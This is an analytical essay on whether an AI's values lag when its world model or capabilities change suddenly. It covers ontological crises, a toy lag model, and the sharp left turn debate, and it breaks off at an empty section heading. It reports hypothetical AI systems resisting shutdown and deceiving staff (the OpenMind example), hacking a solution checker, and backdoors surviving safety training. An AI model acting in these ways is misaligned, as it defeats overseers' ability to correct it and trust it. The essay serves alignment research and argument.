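# Sudden capability gains and the risk that an AI's world model changes faster than its values

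## The claim, its terms and its premises

As an AI system learns, it may come to describe the world in new concepts, and a goal written in its old concepts may then match nothing in the new description. The usual example is a goal of making diamond, which is carbon in which each atom bonds to four other carbon atoms. *Ontology identification*, a reference page on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate about AI alignment, describes programmers who know atomic physics but not nuclear physics and want a machine to turn as much matter as it can into diamond. The machine represents a carbon atom as a basic object, say type 6, so the programmers can easily write the goal as maximizing the number of type-6 objects that have exactly four type-6 neighbours. After the machine learns nuclear physics, its model of the world contains protons, neutrons and electrons but no type-6 objects,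 so there is nothing left for the instruction to count.

A sensible person would reinterpret "carbon" as "a nucleus with six protons". LessWrong calls this move utility rebinding, and treats finding a formula for it as an open problem with no candidate solutions. Reinterpretation also leaves some cases undecided. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. The old concept doesn't determine whether it counts as carbon, because the old theory didn't distinguish isotopes. In the better theory, carbon is no longer a basic thing, and what replaces it comes in several kinds. Someone, or some process inside the machine, has to decide which kind the goal was about, and physics doesn't determine the answer. LessWrong compares this to the question of how much we should care about chimpanzees, once we know that minds have parts and that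 chimpanzees have some of them.

A machine that cannot reinterpret its goal may still keep pursuing it. In an example on LessWrong, a machine built to make diamond can only consider worlds made of classical atoms. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it concludes that its world must contain an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to its sensors. It then tries to make diamond in the world outside the simulation. It is unclear what an observer would see it do.

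A *world model*, or *ontology*, is the set of concepts a system uses to represent and predict the world. An *ontology change* replaces, splits or merges some of those concepts. A machine that learns to predict the hardness of diamond to another decimal place has improved without changing its ontology, whereas a machine that discovers isotopes has changed its ontology. An agent is in an *ontological crisis* when its goal uses concepts that its world model no longer contains.

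De Blanc (2011) posed the problem for artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In his example, an agent that has learned classical physics must keep a region at a set temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the goal does too, but a quantum ontology may contain no atoms. One option is to define the goal over the agent's inputs, as with an agent that maximizes a reward signal, because the possible sequences of inputs stay the same whatever theory the agent holds. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because builders want some change in the world. A reward signal is only a proxy for that change, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. He preferred to translate the goal from the old ontology into the new one, and sketched a procedure for doing so in very small models.

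A goal is exposed to such changes because it has to use the model's categories, as Pärnpuu (2016) explains in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*. A program that analyses gene sequences needs its goal in terms of genes and base pairs, because those are what it can find. Pärnpuu also separates changes of granularity, where a model describes the same environment in more or less detail, from changes of context, where the detail stays the same but a category no longer means what it did (a pointing finger is harmless in one culture and an insult in another). Pärnpuu wrote that the problem was not yet a practical one, because programmers either designed a system's representations or kept close control of them. This is no longer true of modern language models, whose concepts nobody designs.

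### Where a language model gets its concepts and its values

A language model acquires its concepts mostly in *pretraining*, when the network predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's numerical weights to make the correct tokens more likely. The network forms concepts such as "promise" and "enzyme" because they help it predict, without being explicitly taught what they mean.

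*Post-training* is the training that follows pretraining. Developers train the network on examples of good answers. They also have people or other models compare pairs of answers, and reward the network for producing the kind these judges prefer. Many developers add reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding problems, where a program can check the answer. Most of a model's *learned values* come from post-training. These values are the trained dispositions that determine which outcomes a system favours and which actions it refuses.

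A model's dispositions depend on its concepts. In preference training, a *reward model* learns to score answers as human judges would. Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, points out that the reward model is often just a small network, or even a single linear layer, that takes a large model's internal states as input. A linear layer computes a weighted sum of those states, so if they came to represent different things, it would still apply the same weights. A finished chatbot's values are more complicated than a linear layer, but the network still has to represent a request as harmful before it can refuse the request for that reason.

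Both halves of this account are only mostly true. Pretraining text is full of people arguing about right and wrong, so a model absorbs a good deal about values before it is rewarded for anything. There can also be a stage between pretraining and the usual alignment training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used this stage to train models on synthetic documents about their Model Spec, the text that sets out how a model should behave. Two models with identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which spec the documents had discussed. It is unsettled how far such effects reach. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that a related kind of midtraining shifted behaviour on tests close to the training documents but not on more realistic chat and agent tests. It presents these as early negative results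 on one model, so they don't overturn the Anthropic Fellows' finding in *Model Spec Midtraining*, but they are a reason not to rely on it much.

To *refit* a model's values is to train it further so that they apply correctly in its changed world model. Suppose post-training has taught a model not to reveal private information, which it represents as a class of facts such as home addresses and medical records. Later it becomes very good at inference and starts to represent facts by which ones can be inferred from which others. It can now infer a stranger's illness from a list of her purchases, and it is unclear whether that counts as private information. The old category has split in two, and the model's refusal may apply to both parts or only one. Refitting would mean finding cases of the new sort, having someone judge them, and training on the judgements. *Value lag* is the mismatch between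 a model's values and its changed world model that lasts until the values are refitted.

### The gradualist view and the reply to it

On the *gradualist view*, value lag should rarely be large, because a system learns its values and its world model together, and training adjusts the values as the concepts change. Millidge argues that values are fairly simple to learn, and that a system building a general world model learns them with almost no extra effort because people write about them so much. He adds that judging an outcome is easier than bringing it about, just as checking a proof is easier than finding one, so a system's grasp of what is good should extend at least as far as its power to act. Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, describes how training might adjust a network's values in the case of diamonds. The network first learns the concept of diamond from general data, and then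 receives reward when it goes near one. As its world model grows, each new reward again credits the diamond concept, which gives that concept what he calls "job security" against stranger ones that might have replaced it. The network needs no definition of diamond, since it steers towards typical examples. *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* quotes a passage in which Pope expects alignment techniques to mostly generalize, even across the kinds of capability jumps he thinks likely.

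People who make this reply accept much of the argument but object to its timing. If values stay correct because training keeps adjusting them, they stay correct only while training keeps up. A sudden gain in capability could replace the world model first, and the system would then act on values that nobody had fitted to its new concepts. Byrnes (2025) gives the clearest version in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*. He pictures an AI that generates ideas, selects the good ones and builds on them without human help, "repeatedly changing its ontology, ideas, and available options", and asks whether a motivation to be obedient would survive that. His essay concerns the *sharp left turn*, Nate Soares's name for a point at which capabilities generalize far beyond training while alignment does not. The reply is narrower because it concerns changes of concept specifically. Byrnes wrote in early 2025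 that observing the models of the time could not settle the question, because none of them yet learned in this open-ended way to any significant degree.

*Misalignment and Catastrophe* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that learning values and world model together has its own drawback. In its thought experiment, developers train an AI on puzzles and punish it whenever it hacks the program that checks its solutions, hoping it will learn not to cheat. But the punishment could just as well teach it a false belief, such as that hacking the checker never works. The AI would behave the same way in training in either case, but once it corrected the belief, it would lose its apparent scruple about cheating. The example involves a change in a belief rather than a concept, so it doesn't fully support the reply. But it shows how training could shape values and world model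 together and still leave part of what looks like a value in the world model, which is bound to change.

Turner also concedes part of the argument. He and Pope proposed *shard theory*, which CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) summarizes as the idea that values are influences on decisions, activated by particular contexts. Such a value works only if the system recognizes the context. Turner's list of open questions includes how to avoid "catastrophic ontological shift" when an AI's understanding of itself changes suddenly. His example is an AI that believes it is a robot, then discovers that it is running across a server farm. If it values being near diamonds, it is unclear what "near" means for a server farm.

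### Four premises

Spelled out, the reply needs four things to be true:

1. Some capability gains are abrupt relative to the training that shapes values.
2. Some of these gains replace, split or merge the concepts in which the system holds its values.
3. The values do not carry over correctly to the new concepts by themselves.
4. Nothing repairs the mismatch before it matters.

Each premise blocks a different escape, and critics of the reply tend to use different ones.

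Suppose only the first premise is false, and capability never outruns value training. Concepts still change and values still need refitting, but the changes come in small steps, and developers can deal with each as it comes. One commenter on Byrnes's essay argues that if every new model is only 10% more capable than the last, techniques that work on the present model will probably work on the next. Byrnes replies that open-ended learning and scaling are separate ways to improve AI, and that the transition to open-ended learning could do harm even if it doesn't happen overnight. He would bet that the transition takes longer than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and he expects people to waste that time.

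If capability gains are abrupt but don't change the concepts a model's values depend on, the values don't need to be refitted. A model might go in a month from failing olympiad problems to solving them while its concepts of person, harm and permission stay the same. Its values would then be as good or as bad as before. Bad values are more dangerous in a more capable system, but that is a different argument and doesn't require ontology change. Turner's point about job security gives a reason why the concepts that carry values might be the last to change.

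Concepts could also change abruptly and take the values along with them. People often manage this, as when someone learns that water is H₂O and goes on drinking it. They don't always manage it, though. The standard example of a human ontological crisis, which LessWrong and Pärnpuu both use, is a believer who loses her faith. Some of her goals lose their point, while others, such as helping the poor, may survive on new grounds. Millidge mainly denies the third premise. At the other extreme, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* assumes, to see what follows, an AI so alien that no faithful translation of human concepts would fit inside it. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* relies on a much weaker claim, that the bias towards simplicity in neural network training helps "acting smart" extend beyond the training data more than it helps "acting aligned".

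If the values stop fitting the world model but someone notices and corrects them in time, value lag is temporary, like a bug that testing catches before release. LessWrong describes both this case and one in which an ontology change goes undetected until something goes wrong. The system could ask its programmers what they meant, but according to LessWrong, "programmer" is also a concept, and an AI that can no longer identify carbon atoms may have trouble identifying programmers, who are made of them. The harm depends largely on what the system is doing in the meantime. A week of value lag would do little harm in a model under test but could do a great deal in an agent with access to real computers.

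The four premises are less likely to all be true than any one of them is alone. If someone gave each premise an illustrative 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance of all four would be about 24%. But refuting the reply would not show that an AI's values are right, since they could have been wrong from the start. *Misalignment and Catastrophe* lists several ways for that to happen, including an AI that behaves well in training only to avoid modification. The premises may also be linked, because a single choice of training method could make several of them more likely. For example, a system that taught itself for weeks without new human data might gain abilities quickly, rework its concepts as it went and leave its developers few chances to intervene.

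## What "sudden" means, and how values could lag

Whether a gain in capability is sudden depends on what it is measured against. If a network picks up a skill during 1% of a three-month training run, the change looks abrupt on a plot of the whole run, yet it takes most of a day. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) includes this choice of measure in its definition of an ability, so anyone who claims a jump must first name the variable on the horizontal axis, which could be model scale, training time, context length or the amount of post-training. The reply to the gradualist view depends on how fast a system's concepts change compared with how fast training adjusts its values. Much of the evidence people cite for sudden gains uses variables that don't provide this comparison.

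### Four clocks

The best-known jumps appear when researchers compare models of different sizes. They train a family of models, test each finished one, and sometimes find a task on which the small models do no better than chance and the largest does well. (They disagree about how many of these emergent abilities are real jumps.) Suppose a model with 8 billion parameters fails such a task and one with 70 billion passes. The two models are separate networks, and the larger one never had the smaller one's concepts. It formed its own in pretraining, and its developers then trained its values on top of those. So the jump shows the effect of extra size, but it doesn't show that any one model's concepts changed faster than its values.

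Scale could still matter, because a recipe for value training that works on small models might fail on large ones. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, measured how much compute it takes to train models of different sizes to the same safety target, using one recipe on Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The compute needed to correct false answers hardly changed with size. For risky stated dispositions, it grew as size to the power 0.48, so a model ten times larger needed about three times the compute. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, the exponent was 0.89, but Canale counts that result as undetermined. The study is a small pilot with light fine-tuning and two-choice questions, and Canale makes no claim about frontier models. He also corrected each size separately, so he measured the compute needed to fit values to a bigger world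 model. Measuring a lag inside a single growing model would require a different experiment.

A single network can change suddenly during training. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports a distinct transition in a small model that is visible on a linear time axis, whereas earlier work on larger models found such transitions after putting compute on a logarithmic scale. Grokking, where a network generalizes long after it has fitted its training data, is another example. But the transition in the small model came early, around when its text became coherent. A chatbot at that point has had no post-training, so it has no post-trained values that could lag behind its new concepts. A jump during training can cause value lag only if it comes after value training has begun, for instance in a late stage of reinforcement learning, or when a developer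 resumes pretraining a finished model on new text.

A jump in test scores may also reveal little about how the model's concepts changed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, notes that behaviour and internal mechanisms need not change at the same time or equally abruptly. A capability can appear suddenly although the mechanisms behind it developed slowly. In that case, value training might have had plenty of time to keep up with the concepts, even though the score jumped. But the review also notes that if small amounts of extra training can produce a new capability, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one.

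Developers also release models in succession, and each generation usually differs from the last in data and methods as well as size. Each normally gets its own value training, so again no single network's world model has to have changed faster than its values. But the developers' training recipe, tests and written definition of harm carry over between generations, and these can go out of date. The commenter on Byrnes's essay who expected techniques to carry over to a model 10% more capable was reasoning about this kind of change between generations.

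Values can also pass between models without anyone intending it. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to lean towards one demographic group's answers on opinion surveys, then used them as teachers for smaller models. The students picked up the leanings even though their training data contained no explicit opinion questions. A new model might therefore inherit dispositions that suited its teacher's concepts better than its own.

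The fastest change happens within a single task, as a model reads its context. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed ordinary words such as "apple", "bird" and "sand" at random on a grid and generated long sequences by moving from each word to a neighbouring one. Llama-3.1-8B then had to predict which words could come next. Once it had seen enough of the sequence, its internal representations of the words took on the shape of the grid. In a version with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but almost opposite each other twenty layers later, matching their places on the ring. Accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly, though the model's weights never changed. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, offer an explanation, which is that a block of the network that reads a context computes the same thing as a block that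 reads none but has slightly different weights.

This comes closest to what the reply needs, because one system changes its concepts within minutes and value training can't keep up when no training is running. But the effect has limits. When Park and colleagues shuffled the days of the week, the model learned to do the task, but the usual order remained the strongest pattern in its representations and the new order appeared only in weaker ones. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that open models often encode a new meaning and then fail to use it, and that even the best reasoning models tested could not use such novel patterns reliably. The change also disappears with the context, unless an agent keeps notes and carries them between tasks, which would extend the timescale from minutes to weeks.

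### A simple model of value lag

A little arithmetic shows why the choice of clock matters. The model below is an illustration and not a finding. All its numbers are invented, and nobody has a unit for the mismatch between a system's values and its world model. It treats the mismatch as a single quantity, *m*. Changes in the world model add to *m*, and each update (one round of value training) removes a fixed fraction *k* of whatever is there:

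*m* after the update = (1 − *k*) × (*m* before + new shift in the world model)

Suppose the world model shifts by *J* = 10 units in total, *k* = 0.2, and the system is dangerous whenever *m* is above 3.

If the whole shift comes at once, *m* starts at 10, and the updates bring it down to 8, 6.4, 5.1, 4.1, 3.3 and then 2.6. It stays above the threshold until the sixth update. If the same shift is spread evenly over 20 updates, 0.5 units arrive before each one. The mismatch rises to 0.5, falls to 0.4 after the first update, rises to 0.9 with the next shift, and so on. Each update removes a fifth of the mismatch, so updates remove more as the mismatch grows. It levels off at about 2.5, where each update removes the 0.5 that each shift adds. So *m* never reaches the threshold, although the world model ends up in the same place.

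The results so far support both the gradualist's claim that values can follow a large change in concepts and the reply that the same change can be dangerous if it comes all at once. When value training is weaker, the gradual path becomes dangerous too. With *k* = 0.05, its mismatch crosses the threshold just before the seventh update and peaks at 6.4. It also stays above the threshold longer than on the sudden path, because the world model is still adding mismatch after the sudden path has stopped adding any. With *k* = 0, training removes no mismatch, so both paths reach 10 and stay there.

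| Fraction removed per update (*k*) | All at once: peak *m* | All at once: updates that begin with *m* above 3 | Over 20 updates: peak *m* | Over 20 updates: updates that begin with *m* above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 2.5 | none |
| 0.05 | 10 | 24 | 6.4 | 28 |
| 0 | 10 | all | 10 | all from the seventh on |

The mismatch depends on the ratio of concept change to refitting. In a long gradual change, it settles at the shift per update divided by *k*. Developers can keep it down by slowing the change or by making each round of value training more effective, and doing less of one requires doing more of the other. Spreading the shift over 17 updates is enough when *k* = 0.2, but it takes 65 when *k* = 0.05.

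*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) derives the same ratio for an AI assistant that keeps updating its picture of a user's values while those values drift. If the assistant closes a fixed fraction of the gap at each step, the gap settles at the speed of the drift divided by that fraction. In the paper's simulations of sudden shocks to social norms, recovery takes much longer when the assistant updates slowly and strongly influences its user. The paper supports the arithmetic here, but it models drift in human values, so it doesn't help estimate *k* for a language model whose concepts are changing.

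### Abrupt change and unrefitted change

People who argue about sudden jumps often conflate two properties of a change. A change is *abrupt* if it happens quickly by some specified measure of time. It is *unrefitted* if no value training has adjusted the system's values to it. In the lag model, the danger comes from unrefitted change, and abruptness matters only because it tends to produce a lot of unrefitted change at once.

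A sudden capability gain doesn't necessarily mean that people use a model while its values lag, and values can lag without a sudden gain. Suppose a model's concepts shift overnight, and its developers notice, withhold it from users and run six rounds of value training before release. The change was abrupt, but nobody used the model above the threshold. The lag model counts updates, not time, so a long pause doesn't increase the mismatch. Now suppose a developer finishes value training and then spends months improving the model with rewards unrelated to values. Capabilities could rise smoothly, but *k* would be zero or close to it throughout, and the mismatch would add up just as it would after a jump.

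An equation in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) has the same feature. It represents alignment as a number between 0 and 1, which settles at a steady level as long as people keep putting effort into verification. If that effort stops and some pressure to drift remains, alignment decays exponentially towards zero. As in the lag model, this follows from how the equation is set up, so the equation is a precise way to state the worry but not evidence that it is true.

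Smooth progress, then, protects a system only while value training continues and works. A critic who shows that capabilities rise smoothly has answered part of the reply, but still needs to show that training is updating the system's values along the way. The first premise requires gains that are abrupt relative to the training that shapes values. Read strictly, it covers the case where that training has stopped, since any change is fast compared with zero. But someone who defends the reply this way has given up most of what made it a claim about sudden jumps.

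### What the model leaves out

The fraction *k* varies with the training method, the data and what the model has already learned. Liu and colleagues trained eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers, then tried to bring each back to the middle. The copies ranged from complete agreement with Republican majorities to almost complete agreement with Democratic ones. More supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, worked from every starting point as long as the new examples were roughly balanced. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, left the copies close to where they started when the data were balanced, and the most extreme copies needed a clear majority of opposing answers to return to the middle. With some training sequences that included group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning,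 no mixture of answers brought certain copies back to the middle.

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between stages. Fine-tuning a small Llama-3 model on real chat logs raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the probability was close to its peak after 9% of the steps. Preference training afterwards moved most stances much less. The researchers call its effect minimal, although one method raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. They attribute the weak effect largely to popular preference datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers mostly differ in style and express much the same values. When they built pairs that clearly disagreed, DPO shifted the model's stances considerably. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older reinforcement learning method, still barely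 shifted them, probably because it penalizes the model for moving away from its fine-tuned starting point.

Larger models show some sign of the same pattern. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and finds them remarkably similar on safety tests. Later training may have little power to refit values, or the values may have survived it without needing to be refitted, which would support the gradualist view. Even fine-tuning isn't a dependable way to remove a trait. According to Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, removing undesirable examples from the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly badly.

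None of these experiments involved a jump in capability, so they don't show what a jump would do to *k*. But a jump could lower *k* because of how GRPO works. It samples several answers from the model and learns from the differences in their rewards. Liu and colleagues point out that when the answers are nearly all the same, these differences shrink and the training signal weakens. A model that was confident in a wrong classification after a jump would therefore give GRPO little signal for correcting it. In the lag model, a jump that also halved *k* from 0.2 to 0.1 would keep the system above the threshold until the twelfth update.

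The model also depends on training being able to find the mismatch, and often it can't. Zhao gives the example of a rater who compares two answers to a medical question and prefers the more cautious one. The label records only which answer won, not how much the rater cares about caution relative to brevity, so many different sets of values would fit the same labels but lead to different judgments in new cases. In the earlier example, private information was split into recorded facts and inferable ones. Suppose every training example concerns recorded facts, and the AI gets all of them right. Training then has nothing to correct, the developers see a mismatch of zero, and *k* is zero for the inferable facts, which nobody has tested.

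Canale studies this in both a toy model and an experiment. In the toy model, observed alignment stays at 100% while true alignment falls, but he acknowledges that he built this in by including a type of failure that no test detects. In the experiment, he planted a backdoor in the Qwen models, a bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Training that used the trigger removed the behaviour with 128 to 256 examples, but the same behaviour survived safety training done without knowledge of the trigger at four of five model sizes.

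Refitting affects some cases beyond its examples. In the survey experiments of Liu and colleagues, training on one set of questions also shifted the answers to questions it hadn't covered, though by less, and the effect flattened out as the training data became more one-sided. So some untested cases may be partly refitted. But measuring the wrong thing can also falsely reassure a developer. In the simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, people keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them. After a severe shock to social norms, a population strongly influenced by its assistants stayed badly adapted to the new norms but kept using the assistants heavily, because the gap between user and assistant remained small.

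Finally, values in the lag model change only by gradual repair, but real values can also change abruptly. The immigration stances in Bhatia and colleagues' experiment shifted early and fast, so values might sometimes adjust to a sudden change in concepts just as suddenly. Values can also suddenly get worse while the world model barely changes. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which models learned internal directions for misaligned behaviour within a narrow window of fine-tuning steps. In related work by Arnold and Lörch, the behaviour changed well after a peak in the size of the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights during training. That peak could serve as an early warning, whereas behavioural tests alone would have shown nothing wrong just after it.

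## The sharp left turn argument and the dispute over human evolution

The lag model assumes that more value training will bring a system's values back into line with its world model. The sharp left turn argument, which Soares set out in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), gives reasons to doubt this. Soares argues that as a system becomes generally capable, many kinds of experience improve its world model, but nothing comparable keeps its goals as its developers set them.

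### Why capability might outrun alignment

Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI that generalizes far beyond its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. The AI would not need to be trained on its most impressive feats, just as humans reached the Moon even though natural selection never acted on their ancestors' ability to build rockets.

Soares argues that abilities would spread like this because a system can learn many of the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully from tasks as different as games, programming and logistics. He compares these lessons to arithmetic, where a few simple laws cover every case in which people pool their apples and share them out. Because so many kinds of training push a system towards the same way of thinking, he calls good capabilities an "attractor well", a region that systems slide into from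 many starting points.

Learning to think accurately doesn't determine what a system tries to achieve, because accurate thinking is as useful for curing diseases as for making diamond. Soares calls the goal a free parameter. He sees a strong pull towards accurate thinking, but no similarly strong pull towards the goals developers want.

In the last step of the argument, better reasoning undermines the restraints that training has added. A system can usually achieve more of its goals, whatever they are, if it stays switched on, so a system that reasons well about consequences has a reason to avoid shutdown. Training may have given it a habit of accepting shutdown, but Soares expects such habits to disappear, as a person's arithmetic mistakes do once they learn arithmetic properly. Alignment that held up in every earlier test would then fail just as the system's capabilities began to generalize.

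In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the asymmetry in terms of feedback. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and reality "hits back". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, then fixes the belief in a way that fits everything else the system has learned. But a goal can match the developers' wishes in every training case but differ from them elsewhere, and no error reveals this. Yudkowsky adds that intelligence has a fairly simple core and alignment doesn't. He compares training a capable system to accept correction to training a calculator-like mind to do all arithmetic correctly except for answering that 222 + 222 = 555. The exception might hold on familiar problems, but he expects it to break on new ones.

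The contrast isn't absolute, because human raters do penalize a bad goal when it leads to bad answers, and a false belief about something the system never meets also goes uncorrected. The difference shows up when the system acts in unfamiliar situations. If it misunderstands how a new material behaves, its plans fail and it finds out, but a wrong goal doesn't make its plans fail. In terms of the lag model, experience refits the world model automatically, whereas someone has to notice that the values need refitting and supply the judgements. According to Yudkowsky, those judgements aren't fully reliable, because raters make systematic mistakes and a system can earn their approval by deceiving them. Millidge holds instead that alignment generalizes further than capability.

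### OpenMind and the evidence before the turn

Soares illustrates the argument with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems readily pursue objectives that the staff describe in English. The staff teach the systems to let certain characters remove them from a game, as practice for accepting shutdown, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, as practice for limiting side effects. The staff also train the systems on moral dilemmas, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, and find that right answers are as easy to teach as on any other subject. They conclude that alignment was easy.

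Then one of the systems goes through the sharp left turn. OpenMind had also trained it out of wishful thinking, in which it convinced itself that bad situations were unlikely, and this lesson holds in every new domain. Its training to accept shutdown fails there, so it now wants to avoid shutdown and deceives the staff when that is useful. Only the lesson against wishful thinking belongs to the attractor. Wishful thinking spoils plans of every kind, so later experience keeps reinforcing that lesson, whereas accepting shutdown gets in the way of nearly every plan.

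Soares has in mind a transition to whatever kind of general intelligence humans have and chimpanzees lack. This doesn't require recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself to be smarter and then uses the gain to redesign itself again. Humans far outstrip other animals even though they don't understand or control their own minds well enough to do that.

He also gives little weight to good scores before the turn. He points out that chimpanzees follow human cues better than squirrels do, but sees no reason to think that a chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would be more willing than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger and eat only for the sake of its genes. A language model may get better at answering moral questions because it understands them better, which tells us little about what it would do if it had many more options. Yudkowsky adds that some problems can't appear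 early. An AI can't seriously consider overpowering its operators until it believes it would succeed, and a staged opportunity in a simple test environment may not trigger the same reasoning.

Soares himself raises the objection that the sharp left turn argument is unfalsifiable, because its defenders keep believing that alignment is hard while evidence that it is easy accumulates. He replies that he is naming in advance some results he wouldn't count as evidence against his view, such as a language model learning to answer moral questions as well as it answers others. He admits that most of the warning signs he would expect have already appeared, so people who weren't convinced by them will probably stay unconvinced until it is too late. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a sharp left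 turn. Reaching superintelligence without one would settle the question, but too late to be useful.

That is only a partial answer, because Soares doesn't say which thresholds he means. He hopes to recognize them when he sees them, and critics can't hold him to that. Also, if bad early results would have been evidence against alignment succeeding, good ones must be some evidence for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), defends much of the argument but grants this point, saying that the success of alignment techniques on existing systems is good news because their failure would have been bad news. Soares's wording, that such results are "not much evidence either way", is compatible with a small update. So the disagreement is about how small the update should be, which depends on whether one already accepts the asymmetry.

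### What the argument needs

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) splits the argument into claims that can be accepted or rejected separately. The last column of the table below compares these claims with the four premises of the reply to the gradualist view.

| Claim | Status | Nearest premise of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An AI's capabilities generalize to many domains without specific training | core | none |
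| 1a. They generalize in all these domains at the same time | optional | none |
| 1b. They generalize in a discrete jump and not continuously | optional | first: some gains are abrupt |
| 2. Alignment techniques that used to work fail during the transition | core | third: values don't carry over by themselves |
| 3. People can't prevent the transition or align the system through it | core | fourth: nothing repairs the mismatch in time |

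The argument works without the optional claims, though they make the threat worse. A slow left turn would still be dangerous if the old techniques stopped working and nobody found new ones. The reply requires an abrupt change but not a broad one, since a jump in a single field could in principle break a concept that matters. The table doesn't include the reply's second premise, about ontology change, so someone could accept every claim in the table and still reject the reply.

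Krakovna and colleagues suggest several ways capabilities could generalize far. In each, the AI does useful thinking outside the training process, much as human culture advances faster than human genes. It might write documents for its own later use, or search for prompts that improve its performance. Training might also replace its many separate rules of thumb with one general method of learning. Or a system that looked aligned might gain a working memory, and its knowledge might then grow until it reaches a critical point.

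They suggest that a sudden transition could come from a capability overhang. A system's skills improve steadily, but most of them are of limited use until it gains one missing skill, and then they become useful together. The missing skill might be situational awareness, in which the system's world model comes to include the system itself and how developers train and use it. The system could then plan with that knowledge. Of all their mechanisms, this one is closest to the reply because it changes the part of the world model that concerns the system's relations with people.

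They also draw an analogy with few-shot prompting, in which a handful of examples in a prompt get a model to do a task it had shown no sign of being able to do. The model already had the ability, and the examples brought it out. A left turn like this would happen within a single task, on the fastest of the four clocks, and alignment techniques that work by updating the weights could not act in time.

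Claim 3 can come true in two ways. People may miss the transition, either because it is too quick or because they aren't paying attention. Or they may see it but fail to make enough progress on alignment in time, which has little to do with the speed of the transition.

In a later review, Krakovna still endorsed this breakdown but treated the sharp left turn as a special case of a broader threat model on which she saw something of a consensus. The broader model includes claims 1 and 3. It leaves out both optional claims and the strong form of claim 2, that the old techniques are fundamentally inadequate for more powerful systems. She thinks it probably needs a weaker form, that the techniques fail to apply in some way, for example when tools for inspecting a network miss deceptive reasoning. If she is right, the danger from advanced AI doesn't depend on a sudden turn, and evidence for smooth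 progress would remove only one version of it. The reply to the gradualist view does depend on a sudden change, because without one it doesn't rebut the claim that training keeps up.

### Two routes to failure

"Alignment fails to generalize" can describe two different events. In the first, new incentives override a trained restraint. The system understands what its developers meant by shutdown, perhaps better than before, but resists it because staying on serves its goals. In the second, the concepts the restraint depended on no longer exist in the same form. The system may be just as willing to comply, but what it was willing to do no longer has a clear meaning in its new world model.

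Soares argues mainly for the first. He says OpenMind's training fails because a capable system has "instrumental incentives that cut against your alignment patches". Nothing in the story suggests that the system has trouble recognizing an operator or a shutdown.

OpenMind could also run into the second problem. Suppose its system sincerely accepts removal by an operator. In the games, an operator was one character and the system was one player. After the turn, the system represents itself as a set of weights shared by thousands of running copies, and it represents the operators as a company whose staff, contractors and software all send it instructions. If an employee stops one copy, it is unclear whether that counts as removing the system or whether the other copies should stop too. If a script orders them to stop, but the person who wrote it left the company last year, it is unclear whether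 the order comes from an operator. Even with no incentive working against it, the restraint doesn't settle these cases, just as the old concept of carbon didn't settle whether carbon-14 was carbon.

Byrnes explicitly adds this second route. He expects an AI capable of open-ended learning to go through "wave after wave of ontological crises" and to encounter new options and new ideas, some of them about itself. Soares may have moved in this direction too. According to Byrnes's summary of a 2023 discussion between Soares and Holden Karnofsky, Soares argued that open-ended learning requires a system to think about its own thinking, and that this leads it to reconceive itself, which then leads to trouble. Byrnes is unsure about this argument and says he would first want to know more about the algorithm.

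The two routes need different remedies. Clearer communication could help a lot if a system is still trying to comply, because it has a reason to ask what its developers meant. But explaining a restraint more clearly won't help if the system's incentives have turned against that restraint, because the system then has a reason to hide the change. The routes could also combine. For example, if it is unclear whether stopping one copy means stopping them all, a system that does better by running may choose the interpretation that favours it.

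Evidence for one route also isn't necessarily evidence for the other. This matters when interpreting human evolution, the source of most of the historical evidence in this debate.

### Is human evolution evidence?

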